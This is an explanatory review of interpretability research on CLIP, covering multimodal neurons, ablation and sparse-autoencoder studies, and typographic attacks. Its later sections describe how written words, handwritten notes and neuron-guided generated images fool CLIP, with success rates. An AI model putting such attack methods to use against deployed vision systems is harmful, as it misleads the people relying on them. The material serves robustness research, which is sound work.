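In 2005, neuroscientists described a neuron in a patient's brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found units in CLIP that behave similarly. The retraining experiments show that CLIP needs renditions in its training data, but they don't show how the trained network gets from a drawing of a dog to the answer "dog". Units that respond to a concept in any medium could explain both this and why a written word misleads CLIP.

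### Human neurons that respond to one person

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded the activity of single neurons and small groups of neurons in eight people with severe epilepsy. They used electrodes that surgeons had placed deep in the patients' brains to find where their seizures began. The researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a second session, they showed three to eight different views of each pictured subject that had produced a response.

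Of the 993 neurons and small groups of neurons recorded, 132 responded to at least one picture. On average, these responded to fewer than 3% of the pictures. Fifty-one responded to different views of the same person, landmark, animal or object. Only eight of the 132 responded both to a person or thing and to its written name, but not to other names. The Halle Berry neuron also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, whom she played in a film, but not to other pictures of Catwoman.

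Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned against concluding that the brain has one neuron per person. In sessions of about half an hour, they could try only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. Finding a picture that made a neuron respond in so little time suggests that each neuron responds to several things, and eight of the 51 neurons did respond to two different people or objects. The best known of these neurons responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that such neurons respond to spoken names as well.

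The researchers think these responses probably form when someone encounters very different pictures and words connected with the same person. CLIP's training is similar, since captions attach one name to photographs, cartoons and posters. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) compares CLIP with vision-only and language-only networks and reports a resemblance at the level of whole patterns of brain activity. But this resemblance doesn't show what the units contribute to CLIP's answers.

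### What individual units in CLIP respond to

The study of CLIP's units, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, concentrates on the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, which has about 2,560 neurons. Goh and colleagues used three methods to find out what a neuron responds to:

- They ran a large collection of pictures through the network and looked at the ones that activated the neuron most.
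- They adjusted the pixels of an image step by step to make the neuron's activation as high as possible. This is called *feature visualization*.
- They drew English words as pictures and noted which ones activated the neuron most.

Multimodal neurons are in the image encoder, so their responses don't depend on the text encoder. If one responds to a picture of the word "spider", the image encoder has recognized the written word.

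Feature visualisation works poorly for a neuron with several triggers, because it tends to blend them into one confusing image or show only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore trained a probe on the network's lower layers to recognise a theme, such as faces, text or buildings, and steered the optimisation towards that theme. They could then produce one image of a face and another of lettering from the same neuron. They had trouble making feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models and could not say why.

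Neuron 244 responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, comics and drawings of the character, spider-shaped icons, and the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it with a person-detecting neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawn faces or text. Neuron 1330, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$".

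Other neurons respond to the medium, such as a style of drawing or photography. They could help CLIP match a picture to a caption that mentions a sketch, and may partly explain why CLIP can label a lion statue "statue" rather than "lion" when both are on the list of classes.

The researchers picked these striking examples, which reveal little about the other 2,500 or so neurons in the layer. To check, Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76% of them interpretable (95% confidence interval: 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense by itself, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6%.

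The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the subjectivity of the judgements. More importantly, an interpretable neuron isn't necessarily multimodal. A neuron that responds only to photographs of fur is interpretable, but it is useless for recognising a line drawing. The 76% therefore doesn't measure how many neurons respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and words.

The pictures that activate a neuron most strongly can also be a misleading guide to what it responds to. Goh and colleagues studied a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". They labelled over 400 pictures from across its activation range, without knowing how strongly each had activated it. The highest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are far more common, came mostly from pictures of people and seemed to reflect ethnicity.

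Goh and colleagues did the same with about 650 pictures for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, including caricatures and effigies of him. Over 90% of the pictures that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. A strong response is therefore good evidence of Trump, but this doesn't show that most drawings of him produce one, because the drawings that don't are lost among the countless other pictures near zero. They point out this limitation, and the missed drawings are the ones that matter for recognising renditions.

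### From neurons to class scores

Goh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the neurons, using ImageNet's labels, and limited it to an average of about three neurons per class. The correct class was among its five highest-scoring answers for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The classifier could build many classes from a few general neurons. For example, a neuron for dogs counted towards Siberian huskies, miniature pinschers and cocker spaniels.

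The researchers acknowledge that 56.4% is a poor score by modern standards. In a later experiment on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the CLIP classifier got 74.2% right with its first answer alone. A few neurons per class hold a surprising amount of information, but good accuracy requires many more.

In zero-shot classification, the weights come from a sentence instead. If one ignores where things are in the picture, Goh and colleagues write, the score of a picture for a sentence has approximately this form:

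$$\text{score} = \frac{x^{T} W t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the list of neuron activations, $t$ is the text embedding and $W$ is a fixed matrix that the network learned. Apart from the division by the two lengths, the formula is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in $x$ when $t$ is fixed and linear in $t$ when $x$ is fixed. For a given sentence, $Wt$ is a list of weights, one per neuron, and the score is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The length of $x$ doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every class.

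OpenAI presented the neurons as a simple explanation of CLIP's versatility, right after describing its success on sketches, cartoons and statues. Its researchers did not set out the argument step by step, but it seems to need two premises:

1. A neuron that responds to a concept in photographs responds to it in drawings as well.
2. The score of a class is roughly a weighted sum of the activations of such neurons.

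A drawing of a dog therefore gets a high score for "dog", as a photograph does. If the neuron also responds to the written word, the same sum implies that writing "dog" on any picture raises that picture's score for "dog".

The numbers in this example are invented. The score for "dog" is 2 times the activation of a dog neuron plus 0.5 times that of a fur neuron. The score for "cat" uses a cat neuron in the same way.

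| Picture | Dog neuron | Cat neuron | Fur neuron | Score for "dog" | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Pencil sketch of a dog | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Photograph of a cat | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| The same cat with the word "dog" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The sketch has no fur texture and produces a weaker dog response, but "dog" still scores highest by a wide margin. In the last row, the cat neuron is as active as before, but the word raises the "dog" score enough to make it the highest.

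Goh and colleagues used the neurons to choose misleading text to write on pictures. Based on the finance neuron, they chose "$$$" to make CLIP classify a picture as "piggy bank". Based on another neuron, they chose "trash" to make it answer "waste container". Both worked on many photographs. The piggy bank result is more informative because "$$$" is not the class name, so we would not expect the result if CLIP merely matched letters in the picture to letters in the class name.

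This is good evidence that the same units respond to words and objects, and that those units influence the answer. It is much weaker evidence about drawings. A neuron could respond to photographs of piggy banks and to dollar signs but not to a cartoon pig with a slot in its back. A network could also link photographs with drawings without learning to recognize written words.

### Testing the premises

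The sum is an approximation because the pooling step at the end of CLIP's ResNets uses weights that depend on the picture. Goh and colleagues call their simplification "somewhat extreme", though it is exact (up to a constant and the division by length) when all positions look alike.

They also tested the formula by intervention. For a set of emotion words, they used it to find the neuron that should contribute most, then artificially raised that neuron's activation while the network processed a blank image. The emotion word's score rose, as predicted. This shows that the neuron can raise the score, but not how much CLIP depends on it when processing a real picture. The test also involved emotions rather than drawn objects.

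There is less evidence for the claim that neurons respond to drawings as they do to photographs. A direct test would take the neurons that matter most for each ImageNet class and compare their activations on the renditions in ImageNet-R with their activations on photographs of the same classes. A convenient way to do this would be to run the three-neuron classifier on ImageNet-R. Its published score of 56.4% is for ordinary ImageNet.

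It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to vision transformers, which include OpenAI's best CLIP model. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, but these were ResNets. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) used feature visualization on transformers. Features in transformers trained as ordinary classifiers detected single objects or common backgrounds, while some features in the deeper layers of CLIP-trained transformers responded to whole conceptual categories. One responded to a category the paper calls "morbidity", which covers things that look very different but all relate to death or illness.

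Abstract units therefore also occur in models other than ResNets, and they may occur before the last layers. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) studied CLIP with images based on the Stroop test, in which a colour word appears in ink of another colour, and found multimodal colour neurons in earlier layers. But a unit that responds to a whole category in photographs does not necessarily respond to drawings of it, so these findings only partly support the argument.

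The training objective seems to matter little. Goh and colleagues also examined an early CLIP-type model that learned to predict captions word by word instead of choosing among them, and its features looked similar. This fits the evidence from retraining, where changing the loss had little effect on robustness.

### Concepts without a neuron

CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. OpenAI's researchers noticed this when they tried it on their own pictures. They searched hard for a San Francisco neuron but found none, and they couldn't break the answer down neatly into neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city". They believe the information is encoded less obviously, perhaps as a *direction*, a particular combination of activations spread over many neurons.

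Like San Francisco, the vast majority of people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, according to Goh and colleagues. CLIP represents them with combinations of neurons, often ones with related meanings. For instance, the Trump neuron responds weakly to Mike Pence, Trump's former vice-president, and helps to represent Pence. Chance seems to partly determine which concepts get their own neuron. Every model in the study had neurons for Trump and Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom.

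Recognising something thus does not require a dedicated neuron. This is no problem for the formula, because a weighted sum can read off a direction as easily as a single neuron. It is more of a problem for the explanation of accuracy on renditions. Saying that photographs and drawings of a dog share a direction instead of a neuron would not explain the accuracy either. The embedding of the prompt "A photo of a dog." is itself a direction, and saying that both kinds of picture lie far along it only means that CLIP gives both a high score for "dog", which the benchmarks had already shown.

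The neuron account explains correct classifications of drawings only if researchers can identify the shared units without looking at the class scores, and then show that those units produce those classifications. The explanation is stronger when it relies on fewer units and when they were found more independently.

*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) tests whether rich concepts go with robustness by comparing 39 image encoders, including robust CLIP models and less robust networks of the same design. The researchers used Broden, a collection of 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts such as "street", "headboard" and "swirly". For each model, they took the directions on which its class scores depend and counted the concepts that at least one of those directions could reliably detect.

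Robust CLIP models encoded substantially more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet's labels. But the CLIP models that Fang and colleagues had trained on ImageNet-Captions are not robust, and some of them encoded about as many. The number of concepts varied a good deal between models trained on the same photographs with different text, and adding tags to the titles and descriptions lowered it almost to that of an ordinary ResNet-50. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that the number of concepts depends on the training text and does not indicate robustness.

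This is evidence against the idea that CLIP handles renditions well because it has so many human concepts. The quality of the concepts may still matter, since a direction can detect streets in Broden's images but not in drawings.

*Outlier features* did set many of the robust models apart. A few components of these models' output were far larger than the rest, which was not true of any non-robust model. Fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced both the outliers and the robustness. Crabbé and colleagues examined what the most important direction in each robust model encoded and mostly found generic patterns. In two of OpenAI's vision transformers, the best-matching concepts were "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated", which are much less abstract than the Spider-Man neuron might suggest. The researchers suspect that large and varied training data produces both the outliers and the robustness, in which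 case the outliers would be a sign of robustness rather than its cause.

### Removing neurons

The most direct test of whether multimodal neurons explain CLIP's advantage on renditions would be to switch them off. If they do explain it, accuracy should fall more on ImageNet-R than on photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet-R should also fall more than it does after switching off an equal number of other neurons that matter as much for photographs. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) disturbs multimodal neurons and compares the effect with that of disturbing random ones, but in chat models such as LLaVA, which describe images rather than choose among classes.

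Such an experiment would also be hard to interpret if nothing happened. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, point out that many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept, so that others make up for one that is missing. They studied ViT-B/32, where neurons have little direct influence on the image embedding. A neuron adds a vector to the representation of each patch, and attention heads in later layers then carry some of this into the class token. The contribution that takes this route is the neuron's *second-order effect*:

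$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l'}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\; p_i(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\;\; P\,W^{l',h}\,w_n$$

For an image $I$, neuron $n$ has activation $p_i$ at position $i$, where it adds the vector $w_n$ multiplied by $p_i$. The share that attention head $h$ in a later layer $l'$ takes from position $i$ is $a_i^{l',h}$, and $W^{l',h}$ is the matrix the head applies to what it takes. $P$ converts the result into an image embedding. The sum covers all later layers, their heads and all positions.

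Gandelsman and colleagues then replaced these effects with their average over about 5,000 training photographs, so that the effects no longer depended on the picture. Doing this for all the neurons in layer 9 reduced accuracy on ImageNet from about 63% to 29.6%. When they averaged the neurons' activations instead and let the change pass through the rest of the network, accuracy fell only to 52.3%. They attribute the smaller drop to *self-repair*, in which later parts of the network compensate for the damage. The dog neuron may therefore contribute to CLIP's classifications even if switching it off changes nothing.

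Repeating the analysis on ImageNet-R for layers 8 to 10, where the effects are largest, produced the same trends as on photographs. Neurons in these layers evidently matter for renditions too. But this intervention affects every neuron in a layer, whether the neuron responds to a concept in all media, to fur or to nothing recognisable, so it can't show what multimodal neurons contribute.

### Unrelated concepts in one neuron

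Gandelsman and colleagues estimate that a typical neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. When they kept each neuron's second-order effect only for the images where it was largest and replaced it with its average for the rest, accuracy hardly changed. When they replaced it only for the 100 images with the largest effects, accuracy dropped significantly.

They also found that a neuron pushes the image embedding in roughly the same direction for every picture, though by different amounts. Because CLIP's images and texts share one space, they could describe this direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings. An algorithm picked the texts from either the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. CLIP kept nearly its original accuracy when they replaced the neurons' effects with reconstructions that used 128 texts per neuron.

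Some neurons had a clear theme, such as one whose leading words included "snowy" and "frost". Many combined largely unrelated things. One neuron pushed towards "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and its leading image descriptions included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. The pictures on which such neurons had the largest effects showed the same mixtures, for example cars and boats, so the mixtures are not just a by-product of describing each neuron with many texts.

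Goh and colleagues had put only 18% of their sample in this category. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different networks and layers. People who look for a neuron's theme in its strongest responses will also probably find one more often than an algorithm with 128 texts to assign. But Goh and colleagues had noticed some odd combinations too, including a neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. They speculate that such combinations begin with a superficial overlap, in this case spelling, and then spread to everything associated with each concept.

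If a neuron serves both dogs and elephants, an elephant in a picture should push the answer towards "dog". Gandelsman and colleagues turned this into a way of generating images that fool CLIP:

1. Choose two classes, such as "dog" and "deer", and find the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that push most strongly along the difference between them.
2. Collect the 25 words that contribute most to these neurons' descriptions, leaving out synonyms of "deer".
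3. Have a language model write image descriptions that combine those words with a dog.
4. Generate pictures from the descriptions, discard any that lack a dog or contain a deer, and let CLIP choose between the two classes.

The table shows how many of 100 pictures CLIP misclassified, averaged over three runs. For comparison, the researchers also took words from random neurons and words whose embeddings were closest to the difference between the two classes.

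| Picture of | CLIP's wrong answer | Words from the selected neurons | Words closest to the class difference | Words from random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird | Frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship | Automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship | Truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse | Automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

CLIP still classified most of the pictures correctly, and for birds and frogs the difference between the methods is within the variation between runs. But the selected neurons gave the highest error rate for every pair. Clutter alone can't explain this, because the comparison pictures were cluttered too. Overlapping concepts therefore predict some of CLIP's errors, though far from reliably.

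The experiment is also relevant to typographic attacks. A neuron that responds to both spiders and the word "spider" works the same way in the weighted sum as one that responds to both yachts and convertibles, although the first looks like a sign of abstraction and the second looks like a flaw. Either kind raises a class's score when something outside that class activates it.

### Splitting neurons into finer features

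If one neuron can serve several concepts, and one concept can be spread over many neurons, then neurons may be the wrong units to study. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network that looks for better ones. It rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a sum of learned directions, in the form given by *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025):

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, n_j$$

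Each $n_j$ is a direction of length 1, $f_j(x)$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is present, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping most of the $f_j$ at zero. There can be many more features than neurons, so ideally a neuron that responds to both yachts and convertibles would split into one feature for each, and a concept like San Francisco could have a feature even though it has no neuron.

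*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests how well this works on CLIP by scoring each unit for *monosemanticity*, the extent to which it responds to a single concept. Autoencoders with more features, and those that allow fewer features to be active at once, produced more units with high scores. The scores depend on a second image encoder, which measures the similarity of the images that activate a unit. This could be a drawback for studying renditions, because a feature that responds to photographs, cartoons and the written name of a spider might get a low score when those images look so different, even though the explanation of CLIP's robustness depends on such features.

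*Beyond Semantics* (2026) argues that a feature's meaning is only part of its description, and measures how much features in several CLIP encoders also depend on context. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) applies such features to fine-tuning, which usually reduces CLIP's effective robustness.

Kempf and colleagues came closest to testing whether photographs and drawings share features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the image embeddings of CLIP models that they had trained on controlled mixtures of styles. For each class, they listed the 5 to 20 most important features in each style and measured how much the lists for different styles overlapped. They could then compare a model trained almost entirely on photographs with one trained on several styles.

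Training on varied styles increased the overlap. The overlap for clip art rose by 7.1 percentage points when the training data included the other styles but no clip art, and the overlap for sketches rose by 4.1 points when the data included the other styles but no sketches. The models with more overlap also classified these renditions better. The researchers had to use models trained on a larger set of captioned images for this analysis, because the autoencoders extracted poor features from the models trained on ImageNet-Captions.

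This supports the claim that CLIP recognises drawings partly through features it also uses for photographs, and links that claim to the training data. Captions alone don't explain the sharing, since the photographs-only model was also trained with captions but shared fewer features. The evidence is still a correlation, because Kempf and colleagues did not switch off the shared features to see whether accuracy on sketches would fall. Similar embeddings are not always enough for recognition, since bringing the embeddings of doodles closer to those of other pictures did not help their model with classes whose doodles it had not trained on.

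## Tests in which written words mislead the classifier

If the same units in CLIP respond to an object and to its written name, adding writing to an image should be able to change CLIP's answer. OpenAI demonstrated this in March 2021 with the apple that CLIP mistook for an iPod, and with a dog that CLIP labelled "piggy bank" when dollar signs covered the picture. *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021) identifies the dog as a poodle. Earlier attacks on real objects used adversarial patches, stickers with patterns that the attacker has to compute. OpenAI pointed out that a typographic attack requires only pen and paper.

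Goh and colleagues regarded the labelled objects as a proof of concept. They automated the attack because a few pictures don't show how often it works.

### Success rates on ImageNet photographs

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports a test on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The same text was printed on each photograph eight times, in the same places and font. The classifier used the encoder RN50x4. An attack succeeded if the added text changed the classifier's top answer to the target class, so photographs already assigned to that class did not count as successes.

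| Text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The article's text gives a best success rate of 97%, but none of these four has that rate, so 95.4% is safer to quote.

These success rates come from specially selected words, so they do not measure how well an average word would work. Goh and colleagues used neurons to pick "trash", "meow" and "$$$", and they found "shark" by searching ImageNet's class names for short ones that worked well as attacks. The attacks also used eight copies of a word, which is more than most real pictures contain.

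In one example, the word "pizza" was printed on a photograph of a chihuahua. Without the text, the classifier gave similar scores to two breeds, with 17.5% for "Chihuahua" and 14.3% for "miniature pinscher". With the text, it gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. "Pretzel", "broccoli" and "hot dog" also appeared among its top answers, so the word seems to have raised the scores of other foods too.

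All the rates in the table come from linear probes, whereas OpenAI classified the apple with text prompts. Goh and colleagues found both methods vulnerable, but the rates for prompts could be higher or lower.

Using probes makes the result more informative about the image encoder, because a probe has no text encoder and learned what a waste container is from photographs. If "trash" makes the probe predict "waste container", the word must have changed features that the probe uses to recognise the object. However, some of the bins in ImageNet probably have "trash" printed on them, so the probe could have learned the lettering as well. That explanation is less likely for "meow", which appears in few photographs of Siamese cats.

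### A worked example

In the first worked example, the invented photograph of a dog had cosines of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.20 with the prompts for "dog", "cat" and "bird". Suppose someone puts a note reading "bird" next to the dog. The cosine for "dog" falls to 0.25 because the note adds something unrelated to dogs, and the cosine for "bird" rises to 0.28. The scale is still 100.

| Prompt | Cosine without the note | Probability | Cosine with the note | Probability |
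|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog. | 0.27 | 95% | 0.25 | 5% |
| A photo of a cat. | 0.24 | 5% | 0.24 | 2% |
| A photo of a bird. | 0.20 | 0.1% | 0.28 | 94% |

The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their cosines:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{bird}}}{p_{\text{dog}}} = s\,(x\cdot w_{\text{bird}} - x\cdot w_{\text{dog}})$$

Without the note, the score for "bird" minus the score for "dog" is $100 \times (0.20 - 0.27) = -7$, which makes "dog" about 1,100 times as probable as "bird". With the note, the difference is $100 \times (0.28 - 0.25) = 3$, which makes "bird" 20 times as probable as "dog". The higher score for "bird" accounts for 8 of the total change of 10, and the lower score for "dog" accounts for the other 2. The note reduces the angle between the picture and the bird sentence from about 78 to 74 degrees.

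If "bird" were not on the list of labels, CLIP would still classify the image as "dog", with a probability of 73%, even though the note would move the embedding just as far.

### Comparison with the Stroop effect in people

In the Stroop test, people name the ink colour of a word more slowly and make more mistakes when the word spells a different colour. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP pictures of such words, with colour names as the classes. CLIP, which can't take longer over a hard case as people do, had a very high error rate.

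Psychologists have found a similar effect with objects, called *picture-word interference*. People take longer to categorise a picture if it has the wrong word on it, and the delay grows when the word is close in meaning to the picture. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, tested whether CLIP behaves the same way. They put each of 150 words on each of 274 pictures to make 41,100 images. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 named specific ones, such as "dog". The word was red with a white border and sat in the middle of the picture, small enough to leave most of the object visible.

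CLIP's ViT-B/32 then classified each image with the prompt "a photo of a [label]", choosing from either the broad categories or the specific ones. The table shows how often adding a word to a picture changed the model's answer, and how many of the new answers matched the word.

| CLIP chose among | Word in the picture | Answer changed | New answers that matched the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | Broad | 92.8% | 99.3% |
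| Specific categories | Specific | 74.0% | 93.5% |
| Specific categories | Broad | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Broad categories | Specific | 28.3% | 36.3% |

In the last two rows, the written word was not among the possible answers. CLIP still changed its answer to a related category on about 19% and 10% of all images, such as "animal" when the word was "dog". Some of these matches will be luck, especially in the third row, because many of the specific categories are animals. But a match rate of 36% among twelve broad categories is well above chance, so the word's meaning apparently has an effect as well as its spelling.

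Some answers change for reasons other than reading. In a separate test, the word "animal" changed the answer on 58% of the pictures. Two invented words derived from it, "atipol" and "alipil", changed it on 27% and 28%, and the random string "mzwxnmsczp" changed it on 18%. Letters in the middle of a picture hide part of it and may interfere with classification even if they spell nothing. Counting every changed answer as a successful attack therefore overstates how much CLIP reads.

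Lemesle and colleagues tried three prompts stating that a word was printed over a picture of the object, which helped a little. With specific words and specific categories, the answer still changed on 63% to 70% of images, compared with 74% for the ordinary prompt. When the prompt also named the printed word, the figure dropped to 35%. This is probably because every candidate sentence then contained the misleading word, so the sentence for the wrong class gained less from it.

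### Do words and objects share a representation?

Unlike people, CLIP was not misled more often by words close in meaning to its original answer, so writing "dog" on a picture of a cat was no more disruptive than writing it on a picture of a truck. Lemesle and colleagues measured this closeness and found no difference between the images where CLIP's answer changed and those where it didn't. They concluded that CLIP's image encoder represents written words separately from the things they name, which seems to contradict the existence of multimodal neurons.

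The finding about similar words is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose the written word "dog" adds the same vector to every image embedding, and this vector resembles the embedding of a picture of a real dog. The score for "dog" starts closer to the top score on a picture of a cat than on a picture of a truck, which should make the attack easier on the cat. But the added vector also raises the score for "cat", because cats and dogs share features. This makes the attack harder, so the two effects may roughly cancel.

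In another comparison, which is harder to explain away, Lemesle and colleagues found that writing the word "animal" on pictures did not make them more similar to pictures of animals in particular. It should have done so if the written word worked like a picture of an animal.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, provide further evidence that the encoder represents a printed word differently from the object it names. They printed the name of a wrong class on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and trained a linear probe to identify the printed name from the class token. At the last layer, the probe was over 99% accurate for every model they tested. Each image contained one class as an object and another as a word, so the probe could not have told which was the word if the encoder represented words and objects the same way.

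The results are compatible if the embeddings of written words and pictured objects partly overlap. The attacks on ImageNet probes suggest that a written "dog" shares enough with a pictured dog to raise the score for that class. The written word's embedding also contains information that marks it as writing, which may be large enough to hide the overlap when one compares whole embeddings. The prompt "A photo of a dog." does little to separate the two, since it reasonably describes a photo of either.

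### Handwritten notes in real photographs

Adding text digitally to stock pictures is easy but not very realistic. For *SCAM*, nine people photographed objects in homes, shops and streets with a handwritten note beside each one. The set has 1,162 photographs with 660 different objects and 206 different words or phrases, including "pedestrian" and "no left turn". Each photograph also has a version with the writing covered in the note's colour, and another with the same word added digitally. Comparing the versions isolates the effect of the writing, because the object, background and note stay the same.

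The task was to choose between two labels, the object and the written word. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so anything lower means CLIP usually chose the word. Across 99 image encoders, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the digital word by 36.

| Image encoder | Training data | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
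| RN50x4 | OpenAI's | 98.2% | 32.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| ViT-L/14@336px | OpenAI's | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| ViT-B/16 (SigLIP) | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

CLIP chose the handwritten word over the object on two thirds of the photographs, both with OpenAI's best encoder and with RN50x4, the encoder that Goh and colleagues attacked. The rates from *SCAM* still can't be compared with theirs. An attack succeeds more easily in *SCAM* because the word's label only has to beat the object's, whereas an ImageNet target class has to beat 999 others. But Goh and colleagues made their attacks more likely to succeed by picking words that worked and printing them eight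 times.

The average drop of 26 points understates the problem for capable models because it includes thirteen encoders from small training runs whose accuracy hardly changed, or rose slightly, when the writing was visible. These encoders identified the object in only 73% to 91% of the photographs when the writing was covered, and they probably can't recognize written words. Without them, the average drop is about 30 points.

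The number of parameters had no noticeable effect on how much accuracy an encoder lost. ViT-bigG/14 is by far the largest encoder in the table, but it is only slightly more robust than ViT-B/16 trained on the same data. A vision transformer's patch size seems to matter more. Reducing it from 32 pixels to 16 lowered accuracy on images with handwritten words from 61% to 40% for OpenAI's ViT-B and from 75% to 69% for LAION's, perhaps because smaller patches make handwriting easier to read. ViT-bigG/14 is an exception, since it has even smaller patches but does better than ViT-B/16.

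Accuracy also fell as the note took up more of the picture. The size of the writing may not be the only cause of this correlation. Sticky notes are all roughly the same size, so one that fills much of a photograph probably lies next to a small object or one that is partly out of view. Noever and Noever varied the text directly, though only in single examples. On a photograph of a Model T car, the word "bike" in small letters lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, while "mountain bike" and "oxcart" in larger letters changed it. "Meat loaf" had to be larger to change the answer on a crossword grid full of other words than on an empty one.

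*SCAM* covers only English words on sticky notes, and its digital version uses a single font. The digital words may mislead the classifier more because they are easier to read than handwriting. Tests with printed text, such as those on ImageNet, may therefore somewhat overestimate the effect of handwritten notes.

### Captions that repeat the words in a picture

CLIP could learn to read because many captions on the web repeat text visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how common this is in LAION-2B by running text recognition software on nearly two billion images and comparing the results with the captions.

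About 55% of the images contained text, and in 33% at least one word in the picture also appeared in the caption. An exact match appeared in the picture for 15% of all caption words, or 30% when the researchers allowed for small spelling differences, since the software sometimes misread a letter.

Such words are very useful in contrastive training, because few other captions in the batch will contain the same book title or brand name. The task does not reward the model for preferring the object to the writing, so a caption that mentions an iPod would be a good match for the apple with the note.

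Lin and colleagues also checked how much OpenAI's ViT-B/32 relies on such words. They erased words from the images by filling in the area from its surroundings, then measured the cosine similarity between image and caption again. The average for images with text was 0.336. It fell to 0.299 when they erased the words that also appeared in the caption, but only to 0.334 when they erased similar areas at random. When similarities are multiplied by 100 before the softmax, this difference of 0.035 changes one caption's probability relative to another's by a factor of about 30. Some images, however, matched their captions better without the text.

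These figures describe LAION, and OpenAI's own collection may contain less text. LAION excludes image-caption pairs whose cosine similarity, as measured by OpenAI's CLIP, was below 0.28. If CLIP gives high scores to pictures whose text repeats the caption, this filter will keep too many of them, and a model trained on the result will be trained even more to read text in images.

*SCAM* contains a fairly clean test of this. Several of the encoders it lists were trained on selections from CommonPool, a public pool of web images for comparing ways to filter training data. The encoders below have the same design and the same amount of training.

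| ViT-B/16 trained on | Accuracy with handwritten words |
|---|---|
| CommonPool without filtering | 88.7% |
| Images whose captions overlap with ImageNet's classes | 91.8% |
| Images that look similar to ImageNet's | 91.0% |
| Pairs with a high similarity according to OpenAI's CLIP | 71.2% |

Filtering with CLIP reduced robustness by 17.5 points, while the two filters that used ImageNet slightly improved it. The larger ViT-L/14 had almost the same loss, falling from 74.7% without a filter to 57.6% with CLIP's. All of these encoders were at least 98% accurate when the writing was covered, so the difference is not due to poorer recognition of the objects. The filters may have changed other properties of the data, but the loss is what one would expect if CLIP scores pictures with repeated words higher.

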